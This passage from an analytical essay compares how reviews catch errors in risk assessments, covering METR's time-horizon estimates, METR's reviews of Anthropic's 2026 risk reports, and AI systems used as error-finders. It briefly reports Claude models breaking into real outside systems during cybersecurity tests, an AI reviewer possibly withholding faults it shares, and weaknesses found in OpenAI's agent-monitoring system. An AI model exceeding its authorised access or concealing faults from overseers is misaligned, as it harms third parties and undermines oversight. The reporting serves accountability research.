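The mistake was smaller than the legitimate uncertainty in the estimate, so the corrected figure of 11 hours 59 minutes remains imprecise. A defensible decision to use private tasks would have lowered it by almost five hours. The correction was still worth making because it only required changing one number in the code. Reducing the other uncertainties requires more long tasks and more people to time them, both of which METR's researchers describe as very expensive.

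A small error is also hard to see in a range this wide, as in the comparison of chemical-plant analyses. But a reviewer could use METR's published formula to check whether the code maximised the likelihood, however wide the interval around the estimate.

### Running out of long tasks

METR had already enlarged the suite in January 2026, raising the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). But it had measured human times for only five of those 31. None was longer than 30 hours. *How to game the METR plot* had used METR's public task data to show a similar shortage in the earlier suite, which had only 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours, the range in which the best models progressed during 2025.

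By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), even the larger suite was nearly saturated: the best models passed too many of its tasks for their scores to distinguish them. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file as of 6 October, lists 8 May as the date of the latest update.

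Meanwhile, outsiders re-estimated the old results from METR's public data. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and let the data determine the shape of the relationship. Their predictions improved on all 12 of the measures they used. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's own alternative curves had generally given estimates within its 95% confidence intervals, but the new estimates for some older models fell outside them, so the intervals do not cover every reasonable choice of curve.

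On 20 November, METR published new measurements using tasks that take people far longer than those in the old suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information in reporting that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

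The update also included an exercise that called for judgement, in which METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models. They considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An outsider can recompute a time horizon from a table of passes and failures, but checking a score like this requires other experts to grade the same work.

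Nine days later, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-examined the human times. METR ignores attempts in which a person gave up or failed. Accounting for them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas most of METR's own adjustments lowered them. If all the human times were off by as much as individual people's times typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but it could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, who finish faster. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data and asked METR for the rest.

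## Anthropic's 2026 risk reports and METR's reviews

METR publishes the code and data behind its time horizons, but its reviews of other organisations' safety analyses rely heavily on material that outsiders cannot see. Several of these reviews concern Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic publishes an AI risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers dangers such as sabotage by a model acting on its own, the automation of dangerous research, and the production of chemical and biological weapons. For each danger, Anthropic makes several claims, cites evidence for them and gives a verdict in words, such as "very low", instead of a probability. There is less arithmetic to check than in a reactor study, so most of METR's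 criticisms concern whether the evidence supports the verdicts.

### Itemised disagreements and grades

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) already used this approach. For each of Anthropic's main claims, METR rates how clearly Anthropic presented the evidence and how well the reasoning supports the claim, then states whether it agrees. It also lists its disagreements and grades each one as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change Anthropic's key conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the key conclusion, and a critical issue is likely to affect that conclusion. A critical issue is therefore close to a material error, although METR grades weak arguments as well as wrong numbers.

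For the pilot, METR read an unredacted draft, an internal critique by another Anthropic team and sample data from earlier tests. It also interviewed staff and sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it expected the argument to depend on. One of its complaints was that Anthropic had cited Claude Opus 4's weakness against simple tricks as evidence that the model was unreliable on complex tasks. METR thought the weakness was barely evidence of such unreliability, and graded this a minor issue.

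An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, but the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of those 12 were new, so METR dropped more than 11 of the original 23 during the review, many because Anthropic changed its report. Counting only the published issues therefore misses about half of what METR found.

METR accepts no payment for these assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies give it free access to their models.

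### A survey of 16 employees

In the February report's section on automated research, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It treated AI research as an early warning for other fields because it understood AI research best, and argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to doing AI research without people. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

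METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey's most important question, which was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work in steps). Anthropic reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

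Eleven of the 16 at first chose the lowest answer on the form, a chance of under 50%. The other five did not, as Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card, the technical document it publishes with a new model. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up, so the accurate result was 15 answers of under 50% and one missing answer.

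This was a quantitative error because Anthropic's sentence did not match its own survey data. METR learned of it only because Anthropic described the follow-up in correspondence. The public could read in the system card that five people had first answered differently, but not that one of them never gave a direct answer.

METR's original review graded the miscount as a significant issue and the follow-up as a minor one. The follow-up raised the count more, from 11 to 15, while the miscount raised it only from 15 to 16. Anthropic had contacted only the people whose first answers implied more risk, so if any of the other eleven had misread the question in the opposite direction, the mistake stayed in the data. METR graded the follow-up as minor because it saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, although it had received only summaries of the conversations.

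METR found a smaller discrepancy: the survey asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, but Anthropic left that word out of the report. An employee might have thought that large improvements would be enough but modest ones would not, so the omission made the survey look slightly more reassuring than it was.

### What "under 50%" can support

Even with the count corrected, the survey could not show that the risk was very low. METR's larger objection was that the lowest answer covered any probability from 0% to 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 49% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at one in a million.

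Suppose, for illustration, that an AI able to replace entry-level researchers would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the employees thought the chance of such an AI was 40%, the overall risk would be 0.4%, or one in 250. If they thought it was 0.1%, the overall risk would be one in 100,000. In both cases they would have chosen "under 50%" on the survey. A larger sample would not help, because the range would be the same if 1,600 employees all chose that answer.

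METR recommended adding an answer such as "under 1%" or letting people write any percentage. Either change would show what employees believe, but not whether they are right. METR's randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity had made it doubt that people judge such effects accurately. It especially doubted their guesses of how much tools could improve a model they had hardly used.

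The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Employees read in the opening line that Anthropic would use their answers to rule a higher danger level in or out. The table with the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR rated both the wording and the small sample as minor issues.

Two of METR's other objections would hold even if every employee had been certain that Opus 4.6 could not replace a researcher. METR said that Anthropic had not explicitly argued that AI would automate AI research before it automated, say, dangerous biology. It also said that AI could speed up research enormously without fully automating it. If models wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress might still be fast enough to create the dangers Anthropic had described.

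METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By then, customers had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research, and METR had run its own tests of the model. Anthropic had also privately shared other data and examples of the model's mistakes. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report.

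METR graded none of the issues as critical, but said it might have done so without the outside evidence. Its grades therefore depend on whether the conclusion still holds as well as on how bad the reasoning is. The same survey could be a significant issue for Opus 4.6 but a critical one for a stronger model that nobody outside the company had used.

### From the February report to the published review

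The report dates from 24 February. METR began its review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and delivered the finished review on 27 April. It published the review on 8 May, more than ten weeks after the report. Anthropic had meanwhile developed Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that neither document covered. Under the terms of the review, Anthropic could remove confidential details or veto publication, but it did neither.

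METR wrote two versions of its review. The original, which METR recommends to readers, assesses the report as METR received it. The updated version assumes that Anthropic would correct the survey result and add the word "modest", so it omits both issues and lists four significant issues instead of five and three minor issues instead of four. METR (2026) had also written two reviews of an earlier report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, one for the version of 11 February and one for a revised version it received on 3 March.

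METR's updated review dropped the two issues it had raised before the public report had changed. METR told readers to expect a corrected public report, but it is unclear whether Anthropic published one. Reviewers of nuclear risk assessments follow a stricter rule that keeps a finding open until someone independent confirms the correction.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August, was 186 pages long and covered the period up to 15 July. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, could have requested an external review but had not. METR later reviewed two sections anyway.

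Since February, Anthropic had changed the threshold for automated AI research in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules. Anthropic lists 8 July as the current version's effective date. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the new threshold if it observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the increase.

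In the public version of its report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private version's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

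The public wording was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it would have been equally true of a speed-up of 1.2, so readers could not tell from it how close the company was to its own threshold. "Roughly two" alone would have left out Anthropic's view that the estimate was probably too high. Publishing the central estimate with a range would have been better than either phrase.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR was less sure than Anthropic that the models were still below the early-warning threshold, and thought it plausible that they had already crossed it.

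METR's other review, which had come out on 20 October, covered the risk that a model would act against its developers' intentions in high-stakes settings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic again had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither. Its feedback led to small changes in wording and method, but not in the conclusions.

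### METR's own estimate of the speed-up

METR also published its own estimate on 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released, though the team did not use those models itself.

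Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. That score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

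The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR made other reasonable assumptions, such as about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The difference between 1.97 and 2 therefore means very little. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain this lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

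METR also compared recent progress with the average over an earlier period, which may have included an unusually slow stretch, whereas the policy's threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate. If that fastest rate was 10% above METR's average, a speed-up of 1.9 would become 1.7. METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the total speed-up is a factor of 2, AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.8. The policy, as Cotra describes it, does not require AI to explain the whole increase.

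Within days, some commentators made small errors when restating the estimate. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, gave the comparison period as the previous 12 months, but it was about 19 months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) presented the range of 1.3 to 3 as a confidence interval, but it was the team's judgement. Neither error changes the commentators' arguments much.

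Other figures for the speed-up are much higher because they measure how much faster people work, not how much faster the models improve. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. Cotra argues that a figure around ten would still be consistent with overall progress doubling. She assumes that algorithms, which are only one source of progress, must improve two to three times as fast to double the total. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to better algorithms, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so labour must increase to four to nine times its original level. Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find.

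The result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. Under that assumption, labour would have to increase 6.3-fold for algorithms to arrive 2.5 times as fast. If labour had two-thirds of the weight, a fourfold increase would be enough. The agreement with the staff polls therefore only weakly supports either number.

### Redactions and the November filing

METR had much more access for the November assessment than for the February review, and Anthropic no longer had a general right to veto publication. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say where the redactions affected its conclusions, but it warned that the public would have to rely on its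 judgement more than would be ideal.

Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other AI developers progress faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were also commercially sensitive. The argument is plausible, since a competitor would benefit from a description of what makes research faster. But the redactions also prevent anyone outside the two organisations from testing METR's most important inferences. In the 2025 pilot, by contrast, METR had judged the redactions small and reasonable.

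METR disclosed other limits on its independence. Partway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

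In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already met it. Neither statement shows the August estimate was wrong, because that estimate covered only the period up to 15 July, and the policy counts expected as well as observed progress. But both show why readers needed to know in August that the estimate was close to two.

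The main problems in the two reports fall into three groups:

| Problem | Kind | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a missing survey answer as a "no" | Miscount | None |
| Leaving out the word "modest" | Presentation | None |
| Describing an estimate just below 2 as "not yet" 2 | Presentation | Low-risk verdict stands, but readers could not see how close the threshold was |
| Using "under 50%" to support "very low" | Inference | Report's evidence is inadequate, but other evidence supports the verdict |
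| Treating AI research as an early warning for other fields | Inference | METR thought it probably correct but wanted an explicit argument |
| Considering only full automation | Inference | Leaves out another route to the same danger |

Someone with all the survey responses could have corrected the miscount quickly. A reviewer could understand the problems of inference without secret data, although METR needed to see the survey form to know that "under 50%" was the lowest answer.

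### Claude's review of the August report

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a short section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents, workplace messages and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, and Claude began by pointing out its conflict of interest as a Claude model assessing Anthropic's work.

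An AI reviewer can compare a draft with far more internal material than a person could read in the same time, without anyone sending confidential files to an outsider. This could help catch errors like the February miscount, which evidence inside the company contradicted. But a model that shares the faults under discussion may fail to detect them or may withhold them. Anthropic also chose both the reviewer and the question, so the review is an internal check rather than an independent one. Finding every error planted in a draft would not show that Claude is equally candid about its own behaviour.

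METR has also used Claude as a checker. In a July note, Kwa (2026) estimated from the growth in Anthropic's code output that AI coding tools had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Kwa discloses that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had. He also discloses that others at METR disagreed with the conclusion and with the modelling assumptions, which checking the mathematics could not have settled.

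### Corrections to published figures

Anthropic has publicly corrected at least one safety count. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of model activity, it reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives the corrected count of four, including one from January involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

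METR did not find the fourth incident, but preparing for its review led Anthropic to look again, much as *Anaesthesia*'s requests for data led some authors to discover their own mistakes. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a first scan to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access and Claude to examine those. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The result is reassuring about coverage, but it is not fully independent confirmation because Anthropic again relied on an AI to recognise incidents.

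The August risk report also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This was a change of judgement rather than the correction of an error. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but changed the rating to reflect uncertainty rather than new evidence.

Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's system cards put the company's speed-up at no less than 1.5 and later at about 1.7, before METR's 1.9. These increases were not corrections either. The last one came from adding newer internal models to the data, so it does not show that the earlier figure was miscalculated.

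METR and Redwood Research, another research group, found weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it had patched the ones affecting its working systems, but that METR had not verified this. The exercise tested safeguards rather than published numbers, so it provides little evidence of how often OpenAI's system cards contain quantitative errors.

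METR has reviewed at least five Anthropic reports or sections since 2025 and found a plain miscount in at least one. This is not enough to estimate how often Anthropic's reports contain such errors, because the sample is small, METR did not set out to recalculate every figure, and Anthropic fixed some problems before publication. The reviews also cover only Anthropic, so they can't be used to estimate the rate at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or across the AI industry.

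## Which kinds of review caught which errors

METR caught Anthropic's miscounted survey answer because it could read the company's account of the follow-up. In the other cases, too, the errors reviewers found depended largely on what they could see. The table compares the eight cases, with separate rows for ERROR and AI 2027 because their bounties work differently. Except where noted, the delay is the time between publication of the analysis and publication of the errors.

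| Case | Kind of review | What reviewers could see | Errors found | Errors missed | Delay | Did the conclusion change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study | Government panel | Published report and comments on the draft | Wrong strontium level, unjustified averaging, faulty smoothing | Unknown | 3 years | Yes: the NRC stopped relying on the total risk |
| Ammonia plant | Seven parallel analyses | Same documents and site visit | Vague definitions, unstated inputs | At least two apparent slips in the tables | None: part of the project | No single conclusion to change |
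| Side-effect meta-analyses | Recheck against sources | Trial reports and registries | Mismatched data for 1,762 trials | Errors in the trial reports themselves | 2 to 7 years | In 19 of 563, by statistical significance |
| Drug models at NICE | Compulsory paid review | Working model and its sources | At least 143 in 41 models | Unknown, perhaps dozens | None: before the decision | No sign that an error led to a rejection |
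| CovidSim | Public inspection and a rerun | Rewritten code and input files | Faulty handling of random seeds | The rerun could not expose a faulty input file | About 2 months | No |
| ERROR | Paid, assigned reviewer | Data and code, with consent | Errors in all six papers | Unknown | Usually years | In one of six |
| AI 2027 | Open bounty | Public code and write-up | Mislabelled graph, dates that did not fit the stated method | Unknown | 2 months | Not the main one |
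| METR's time horizons | Correction by METR | All code and data | Penalty on steep curves | Unknown | About a year | No |
| Anthropic's February report | Outside review by METR | Confidential material and correspondence | Miscount, missing word, weak inferences | Unknown | 10 weeks | No |

Averaging the error rates across these fields would be meaningless because they are calculated differently. The 17% for side-effect meta-analyses is a share of trials, the 95% for NICE models is a share of documents, and ERROR's one in six includes only papers whose core conclusion changed.

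### Access and timing

Reviewers who have only the published document can find numbers that contradict each other, such as the Reactor Safety Study's strontium figures or a p-value that does not fit its test statistic. They also need the source to find a miscopied number, and the working file to find a wrong formula. NICE's review groups get all three, which probably helps explain why they report errors in nearly every model.

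Access isn't enough if nobody does the relevant check: METR's fitting mistake sat in public code for about a year.

NICE's procedure also puts the review before the decision. By contrast, Britain had been in lockdown for two months when Eglen's certificate for CovidSim came out, and Anthropic had developed a more capable model by the time METR published its review of the February report. Reviews this late can improve the next analysis but can't inform the decision the first one supported.

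### Errors planted in journal manuscripts

Nobody knows how many errors the documents in the eight cases contained, so the cases cannot show what share each kind of review catches. Experimenters can measure that share by planting the errors themselves. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who sent back reports mentioned an average of two of the eight weaknesses. Neither hiding who had written the paper nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports significantly changed the number of weaknesses they found.

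Baxt and colleagues (1998) wrote a fictitious report of a migraine drug trial with 10 major and 13 minor errors and sent it to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. The roughly 200 reviewers who responded found about a third of the major errors on average. Two-thirds of these reviewers did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

The largest of these experiments also tested training. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, randomly assigned 607 reviewers for the *BMJ* to a workshop, a self-taught course or no training. Each reviewer was asked to assess three papers, one before training and two after, and each paper contained nine planted major errors. Before training, reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine (29%). On the next paper, the two trained groups found 3.1 and 3.0, and the untrained group found 2.1. Six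 months later, there was no longer any evidence of a benefit. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

These rates are about half the 60% that Panko reports for people inspecting spreadsheets, but the tasks were different. Most of the planted errors were faults of method, such as a biased way of assigning patients to groups, rather than wrong sums. The journals had also asked reviewers for an opinion on the paper, not a complete list of errors. A reviewer who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to keep looking, so the counts probably understate what a determined reader could find, though they are still a fair measure of what reviewers report to an editor.

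Journal reviewers, like spreadsheet inspectors, tend to notice the same errors, which limits the benefit of adding more reviewers. In Schroter and colleagues' trial, reviewers caught biased assignment of patients more often than any other error in each of the three papers.

### Language models as error-finders

Researchers have since run similar experiments on AI systems. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, used AI to plant 713 errors in machine learning papers, each meant to invalidate a main claim, and let five models name up to ten suspect passages per paper. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, planted 90 errors in copies of five papers that team members had co-written. They also ran their checker, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, on 2,500 published AI papers and verified a sample of the results by hand.

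Three tests used newer models. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested their own company's tool on real errors that had led to corrections or retractions in mathematics and computer science. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and also gave the AI systems clean copies to see how often they raised false alarms.

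| Test | Errors to find | Share found by the best system | Share of its flags that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | 713 planted | 39% | – |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 planted | 60% | 17% |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 real | 90% | – |
| Litvak | 100 planted | 71% | – |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 planted | 71% | 3% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 planted | 81% | 13% |

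Most of these rates are well above the journal reviewers', but none of these experiments tested people and AI systems on the same papers. Jayaram and colleagues' result, 26 of 29 errors found, is the most relevant to real mistakes, but the sample was small and the errors were already public, so the model could have learned about some of them in training. A single call to the same model found 16 of the 29. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since these tests, so current systems probably find more.

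AI systems were best at finding wrong numbers. On Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics papers, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code found 91% of the numerical errors, but no system found more than 47% of the planted errors in citations, such as a misquoted value or a reversed finding. The team's own system, Skepthical, reached 47%. It has to open the cited papers, which Claude Code could have downloaded but never did. The citation errors resemble the copying mistakes in the side-effect meta-analyses.

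The instructions mattered as much as the tools. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code a one-sentence request for a referee report, it ran no calculations and found 29% of the astrophysics errors. With detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 scripts and found 61%. Knowing that an AI reviewed a document is therefore of little use without knowing what its users told it to check.

Omissions were the hardest errors to find. In Litvak's test, all the systems together found 93 of the 100 errors, and the other seven were all cases where Litvak had deleted something, such as a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. This is a serious weakness for checking risk assessments, which often leave out whole causes of accidents. Pooling different systems helped a lot because they missed partly different errors, and the best one alone found only 71. Running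 the same model three times found nothing new.

### False alarms

Someone has to check every reported error, so the time spent on false alarms can cost more than the search. GPT-5.5, the best system in Litvak's test, cost about 30 cents per paper but made 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak did not measure how many of them were wrong. At five minutes a comment, a person would need more than four hours per paper to check them.

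Bianchi and colleagues checked 316 of their system's flags by hand and confirmed 263. They considered 86 of the confirmed mistakes potentially substantive, but they had sampled only papers in which the checker had already flagged a substantive mistake. Across all 2,500 papers, the checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99% of them. If 83% of its flags are real and it finds 60% of the mistakes present, the true average is about

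$$\frac{4.7\times0.83}{0.60}\approx 6.5$$

mistakes per paper. This assumes that real mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful.

For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags in Zubeldia and colleagues' test were clearly false. But among flags about mathematics, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Other AI models and automatic calculations made these judgements, so the rates are less certain than Bianchi and colleagues'. In Google's survey of authors who had used its tool, more than 90% found the feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 56% of respondents at a theoretical computer science conference and 65% at a machine learning conference rated it as mostly or entirely factual.

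Weaker models can be useless as a filter. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) describes a test in which three openly downloadable models were asked whether published articles contained "clear errors". All three answered yes for most articles, and Google's Gemma 3 27B for almost all. Even if some of those answers were right, they would not help an editor decide which articles to examine.

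### Sixty times 7,000

A study of black plastic became a popular example of what AI checkers could prevent. In September 2024 the journal *Chemosphere* published research by the American advocacy group Toxic-Free Future and a Dutch university, who had found flame retardants in kitchen utensils, toys and other household items. They estimated that a person cooking with contaminated utensils would take in 34,700 nanograms a day of one retardant, BDE-209. The US Environmental Protection Agency's reference dose, a daily amount unlikely to cause harm, is 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. For a 60-kilogram adult, that is

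$$60 \times 7{,}000 = 420{,}000\text{ nanograms a day}.$$

The authors wrote 42,000. Exposure therefore seemed to be 83% of the reference dose, when by their own estimate it was 8%.

The Los Angeles Times (2024) credits the discovery to Joe Schwarcz, who directs McGill University's Office for Science and Society. He explained the mistake in the office's article for the general public, *Are Black Plastic Spatulas and Serving Spoons Safe to Use?* Any reader could have done the same multiplication, but the journal had published the paper with the error.

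Liu, Brandsma and Schreder submitted a correction on 26 November, and the journal published it on 15 December. *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’* (2024) changed the reference dose to 420,000 and replaced the statement that intake "would approach" it with one that intake was an order of magnitude lower. Liu and colleagues said that the paper's overall conclusion still held. Toxic-Free Future (2025) adds that the comparison had not appeared in the paper's highlights, abstract or conclusion. The multiplication error does not affect the finding that the products contained flame retardants, but it was material for a reader deciding whether to throw away a spatula.

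The first correction left the estimate of 34,700 nanograms in place, which was also wrong. Mark Jones, a retired industrial chemist, describes in *A Failed Quest* how he traced this figure to the average for all 20 products tested in detail, including toys and hair accessories, although the paper presented it as the median for kitchen utensils. Jones says the authors deny this. After he wrote to the journal, Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2025) acknowledged in *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’* that they had misinterpreted the exposure formula, which came from an earlier study of plastic in hot cooking oil. They lowered the estimate to 7,900 nanograms, or about 2% of the reference dose.

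Jones still wants the journal to retract the paper. One of his objections is that the new estimate relies on samples from the utensils' handles, which don't normally touch hot oil. Retraction Watch's *Viral paper on black plastic kitchen utensils earns second correction* quotes him as saying that the update still doesn't correct all the mathematical and methodological errors.

*Nature* reported that researchers had quickly shown that an AI model could have spotted the multiplication error in seconds, according to USAf's *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (2025). That is believable, but it was an unusually easy error. To find the misused formula, a checker had to read the earlier study and compare it with the new calculation, and AI systems were much less reliable at checking sources. The Black Spatula Project, which uses AI to look for errors in papers, had a false-alarm rate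 of about 10%, according to heise online's *No more calculation errors?*

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). The defence company BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the government's review, wrote in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers".

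Some of the faults could be found without special expertise. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* repeats the Haddon-Cave review's finding that BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". BAE had not properly assessed Hazard H73, a catastrophic fire around the hot-air duct, which was in both groups. The review also found errors of fact, analysis and risk classification in the rest of the work.

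QinetiQ and the ministry missed these problems partly because BAE misled them at meetings in 2004, giving the impression that it had finished the task properly and that they could sign it off. The ministry also accepted the safety case with little review or challenge, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, and Haddon-Cave regretted that neither the ministry nor QinetiQ had asked "some intelligent questions". The officer who signed the safety case had not checked it carefully either, as the London Review of Books notes. A reviewer who asked for a list of open hazards would have learned that the work was unfinished.

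The ministry's dual role made an effective check less likely, because its Nimrod team had helped produce the document that the ministry then accepted. But while independence protects reviewers who find problems, it does not ensure that they look for them. QinetiQ's formal independence did not help, and less independent reviewers have done better. The director of the Reactor Safety Study helped choose the panel that severely criticised the study, and Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of the February report.

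The cases also differ in whether anyone has to act on what reviewers find. A NICE committee has the review group's critique when it decides on a drug, whereas ERROR can only recommend a correction. Under a rule like the American nuclear industry's procedure for closing findings, the officer who signed the safety case would have had a list of unresolved hazards, though H73 might still have been assessed incorrectly.

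## What AI risk reports could adopt

The rules on AI risk reports have no equivalent of the nuclear industry's procedure for closing findings. By late 2026, the European Union, California and New York had made rules for the companies that build the most advanced models, and some companies had added voluntary commitments. Several of these rules and commitments involve outsiders in testing or review, but none explicitly requires anyone to recalculate the numbers in a report.

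### What laws and company policies require

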